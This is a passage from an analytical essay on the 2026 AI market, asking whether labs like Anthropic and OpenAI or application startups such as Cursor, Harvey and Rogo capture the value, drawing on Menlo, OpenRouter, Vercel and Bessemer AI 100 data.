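In the coding market, for example, other companies have lost share to the labs even as their own sales grew. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the market grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. These figures imply that the rest of the market was worth about $3.4 billion a year earlier, so its share fell from more than three quarters to 29%.

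Business AI as a whole followed the same pattern. By Menlo's estimates, the labs' share of spending rose from 50% to 69%, while total spending rose from $33 billion to $177 billion. The labs have taken most of the new money so far, but everyone else's combined sales still more than tripled, to about $55 billion. That figure includes established software firms, so it doesn't show how well startups did. If total spending grows more slowly, a gain for Claude Code will more often be a loss for a competitor.

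### Did Anthropic keep its best technology for itself?

The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* (June 2026) described growing distrust among companies that buy Anthropic's models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model, and had reduced Fable 5's performance on tasks related to building AI software or hardware, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Some developers feared Anthropic would extend such limits to basic features of their apps and keep the best technology for its own products.

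Anthropic said its reason was to stop rival labs and foreign adversaries from using its models to improve their own technology. After a public backlash, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the article, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*.

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z predicted in April that eventually only model developers would have the most powerful models, and everyone else would get smaller ones. Casado sat on Cursor's board, so he knew the problem well but was not a neutral observer.

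The limits on Fable 5 are weak evidence that he was right. A company that checks contracts or answers phones was unlikely to run into them. Companies that train their own models, such as Cursor and Cognition, had more to lose. If the limits covered that training, Anthropic was making it harder for its customers to rely on it less.

The dispute over Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool, better illustrates a supplier's leverage. Weeks before the April launch, Anthropic asked the design software companies Figma and Canva to act as partners, The Decoder reports. Shortly before the release, Anthropic added so many features that the tool competed directly with their products. Figma pulled out, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

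Anthropic used to warn customers before launching products that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does, according to PYMNTS. A customer that learns of a rival product at the last minute has little time to respond, even if it keeps the same access to the model.

Customers also worry about what the labs learn from them. Semafor points out that the labs send engineers to help banks, retailers and manufacturers use their models, and that those engineers learn how the businesses work. The labs deny that they will use customers' data to replace them, and their terms of service for businesses support that denial. But the labs can still see which kinds of products are selling well without reading customers' documents.

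At an investors' event in June, Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, called the question of trust "fair" because Anthropic both builds models and sells applications. He also said that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor". That was true of Cursor, whose revenue kept rising, but it later became part of a model developer, so its survival is weak evidence that an independent application company can survive.

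### Anthropic's products for finance and law

Anthropic released Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services in May 2026. PYMNTS, citing The Information, counts 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic, starting with Claude Code in February 2025. The finance and legal features compete with startups such as Rogo and Harvey, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026).

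We don't know how the finance agents affected sales at Rogo or Hebbia. Measuring the effect would require each company's number of paying customers before and after May, and what they paid. The accounts of The Information's article don't mention Hebbia, but it faces the same competition because Claude can also answer questions about documents.

Application companies could lose revenue without losing customers. A bank that is happy with Rogo could keep using it and still ask for a discount, since it now has a credible alternative.

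Harvey's president announced that the number of tokens it processed had grown 14-fold in six months, Semafor reported in July. Lawyers were clearly giving it more work, but most of that period was before Claude for Legal came out. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so Harvey's revenue probably grew much less than 14-fold. Because Harvey rents most of its models, much of the extra work also increased its suppliers' sales.

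### Does a choice of models protect application companies?

Application companies that offer several developers' models, such as Cursor and Perplexity, have some protection because they can switch developers. If switching is easy, a developer that raises its prices or withholds a feature will lose business.

Developers switch models quickly. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Models there have a half-life of about six weeks, and most traffic goes to models less than two months old, according to Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Vercel's October data also showed a growing willingness to switch, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

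But a startup that replaces one version of Claude with the next still pays Anthropic. The half-life figure counts these changes along with switches between suppliers, so it is better evidence of how fast labs release models than of how much power they have over customers. Companies that use a gateway also usually chose it because they want to switch.

A choice of models is valuable only if more than one lab makes good ones. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding startup Amp, told The Information that a single winner could "push around and stomp" its customers. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were close enough that an application company could bargain with one lab by threatening to switch to the other. A dispute with both would be harder to handle, since together they supply most of the closed models that businesses pay for.

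### Open-weight models as another source of supply

Open-weight models give application companies an alternative to closed models, and their use on gateways grew in 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August, and heise online reports that it had passed 70% by October. *State of AI 2026*, an annual report from OpenRouter, another gateway company, shows a rise from 31% to 78% in a year.

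Their share of spending is much smaller:

| Where the data come from | Period | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 78% | A little over a quarter |
| Menlo Ventures' estimate for businesses | 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Menlo's figures are probably closer to what most companies do, since gateways attract developers who care about price. But many application companies care about price too. Open-source models made up 40% of the application layer in an investment firm's survey of about 305 executives at software companies building AI products, according to SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy*.

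In October, a million tokens on OpenRouter cost 52 cents from closed models and 8.4 cents from open ones, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). At those prices, a company that moved half its tokens to open-weight models would cut its bill by about 42% and could still use closed models for the hardest work.

Quality is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Stanford HAI describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on one widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average and finds that either kind can do jobs that would take a person less than eight hours.

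Buyers still pay much more for closed models to avoid that lag. On OpenRouter, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October. Nicolas argues that open-weight developers catch up with each closed model, but Anthropic and OpenAI have usually released another by then. The median gap between their releases is eight weeks, half the time open models take to catch up.

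The price gap could also have widened because open-weight models took on a larger share of agents' work. Agents repeatedly send the same instructions and files to a model, and gateways charge much less for text the model has recently processed. OpenRouter found that agents paid 12 cents per million tokens in November, compared with 41 cents for people. A larger share of agents' work would have lowered open-weight models' average price even if no developer had changed its prices.

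The spending figures are better evidence of the labs' strength. Developers can choose cheap open-weight models on OpenRouter, but they still spend nearly three quarters of their money there on closed ones, presumably because they think the difference between the models matters for at least some of their work.

How much the labs can charge depends on how fast the best models improve. According to 董 in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*, Ev Randle, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, describes two opposite outcomes. If models reach a ceiling and open-weight ones get to 95% of the leaders' ability, the labs will struggle to charge extra. If the labs' models learn to improve themselves, the labs could pull away and charge almost whatever they like. The gap between open-weight models and the labs' models was about as wide in September 2026 as at the start of the year, which fits neither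 outcome.

### Who benefits when models get cheaper?

A fall in model prices helps an application company only if the company can keep some of the savings. Its competitors' costs fall too, so one of them may cut its prices and force the others to follow. Most of the savings would then go to customers.

Cheaper tokens haven't lowered bills, either. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, but customers bought 52 times as many tokens, so they spent 8.4 times as much. A startup with usage-based pricing can pass that increase on to customers until they object. Shopifreaks reports that Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing raised customers' bills and that some firms, including Uber, capped their employees' use.

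Some application companies kept more of their revenue in 2026. SaaStr reports that margins were expanding at the software companies in the survey. This is encouraging for application companies, but many of the companies surveyed also sell ordinary software, which costs little to run. Randle considers a very high gross margin a bad sign in an AI application because it suggests that customers aren't using the AI.

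### Customers' data and specialist work

A product becomes harder to replace as a customer stores more records in it and builds habits around it. A law firm, for example, may have spent a year storing its standard contracts in a product, setting rules about who can see which client's files, and teaching lawyers to use it. Repeating that work isn't worth it for a slightly better model.

This argument works better for older software companies than for most of the other 32. As Rike and Buchanan point out, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and SAP already hold their customers' data and have earned their trust over years. Established firms get most of the AI spending in IT, data science and human resources. Startups have the advantage mainly in coding, where the labs are strongest. Coding agents also make it cheaper for a business to build its own application instead of buying one.

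Specialist and regulated work offers startups more protection. Madrona's *Introducing the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40* (2026) reports a survey of business buyers in which data security and privacy were the most important criteria for choosing AI products and among the top three for 78% of companies. A startup that records everything its AI does and knows what a bank's regulator will ask for can win a sale even when its competitors use the same model. PYMNTS reports that some companies are responding to Anthropic this way.

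Distrust of the labs should help such companies, but less so if they rely on the labs' models. A bank may buy from a startup because it doesn't want Anthropic to see its documents, but the startup may send them to Claude. To keep those documents away from the labs, the startup has to run its own model or an open-weight one.

OpenEvidence, which doubled its revenue in seven months, is the best example of a specialist that did well in 2026. Its field, healthcare, is the third-largest market for applications not sold by the labs, at $3.7 billion, behind coding and general AI assistants, according to Menlo Ventures. The labs are targeting all three, so independent companies are selling the most in markets where they compete with the labs. Avoiding that competition doesn't seem to be necessary for growth, at least while demand is rising this fast.

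### What does Sequoia Capital think?

Second-hand reports of The Information's May ranking contradict each other about whether Sequoia favors application companies or model developers. MediaPost reports that it favors applications, and is the only one to quote the firm: "Tools people actually use will win."

Sequoia's own writing supports MediaPost. In *Generative AI's Act o1* (October 2024), partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady called applications the most interesting layer for venture capital. They noted that the shifts to cloud and mobile had each produced about 20 application companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and they expected AI to do the same. They saw models mainly as a business for large tech companies and financial investors.

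That view is about where a venture capital firm should look for new companies. It doesn't imply that model developers will earn less, and it was more than a year and a half old when The Information published the ranking. Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI and has since invested in Anthropic. It also backs application companies such as Harvey and led ElevenLabs' February funding round. Sequoia seems to favour applications for startups while owning part of both leading model developers, so it can profit whether application companies or model developers keep the value.

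### The AI 100 and its survey

The venture capital firm Bessemer surveyed more than 300 AI companies while choosing companies for the AI 100, published on 12 November 2026. According to Buchanan, 87% expected value to go to application providers rather than frontier labs over time, yet the labs held 55% of the list's total value of $3.6 trillion.

The respondents were AI startups, and the ones that sell applications were predicting their own success when they gave that answer. Buchanan doesn't break the answers down by type of company, but the list has 40 application companies and nine labs. If the respondents were a similar mix, you would expect a large majority to choose applications.

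Bessemer isn't neutral either, because like Sequoia it has invested in both application companies and model developers. It had put more than $1 billion into AI startups by 2025, according to its *The State of AI 2025* (2025), and it took part in Anthropic's March 2025 funding round. Newcomer runs the conference where it and Bessemer unveiled the list, and many of the listed companies' founders have attended that conference.

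Valuations reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so the 55% is also a kind of forecast. It contradicts the survey more than it seems to, because investors could have backed application companies and mostly didn't.

Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer list Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, which together make up 92% of the labs' $1.97 trillion value. The other seven labs are worth about $157 billion, a quarter of the $629 billion that the 40 application companies are worth. Investors are betting on two labs, and they don't seem to think that developing models is a good business in general.

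These totals depend on loose categories. The list's page labels ElevenLabs a foundation model company and Stripe, a payments firm worth $159 billion, an AI application company. If Buchanan's total for applications includes Stripe, a quarter of it comes from a business that was large long before ChatGPT. The figure for Anthropic also predates its IPO. At the $2 trillion that 龙 gives for the IPO, the labs' share of the list would be about 65%.

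In the survey, 57% of respondents run most of their work on closed frontier models, and respondents expect that share to fall to 36% as they add open-weight models and ones they have trained themselves. Companies know their current use better than the future of the industry, so the 57% is more reliable than the 87%. The 36% is a forecast, and it probably depends on a second forecast, made by 79% of respondents, that the leading models will converge in quality within two to three years.

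Even if the forecast is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep most of the money, as closed models have done on OpenRouter. Most respondents (85%) expect demand for computing power to exceed supply. A shortage would raise costs for application companies that run their own open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI have already reserved enormous amounts of computing power.
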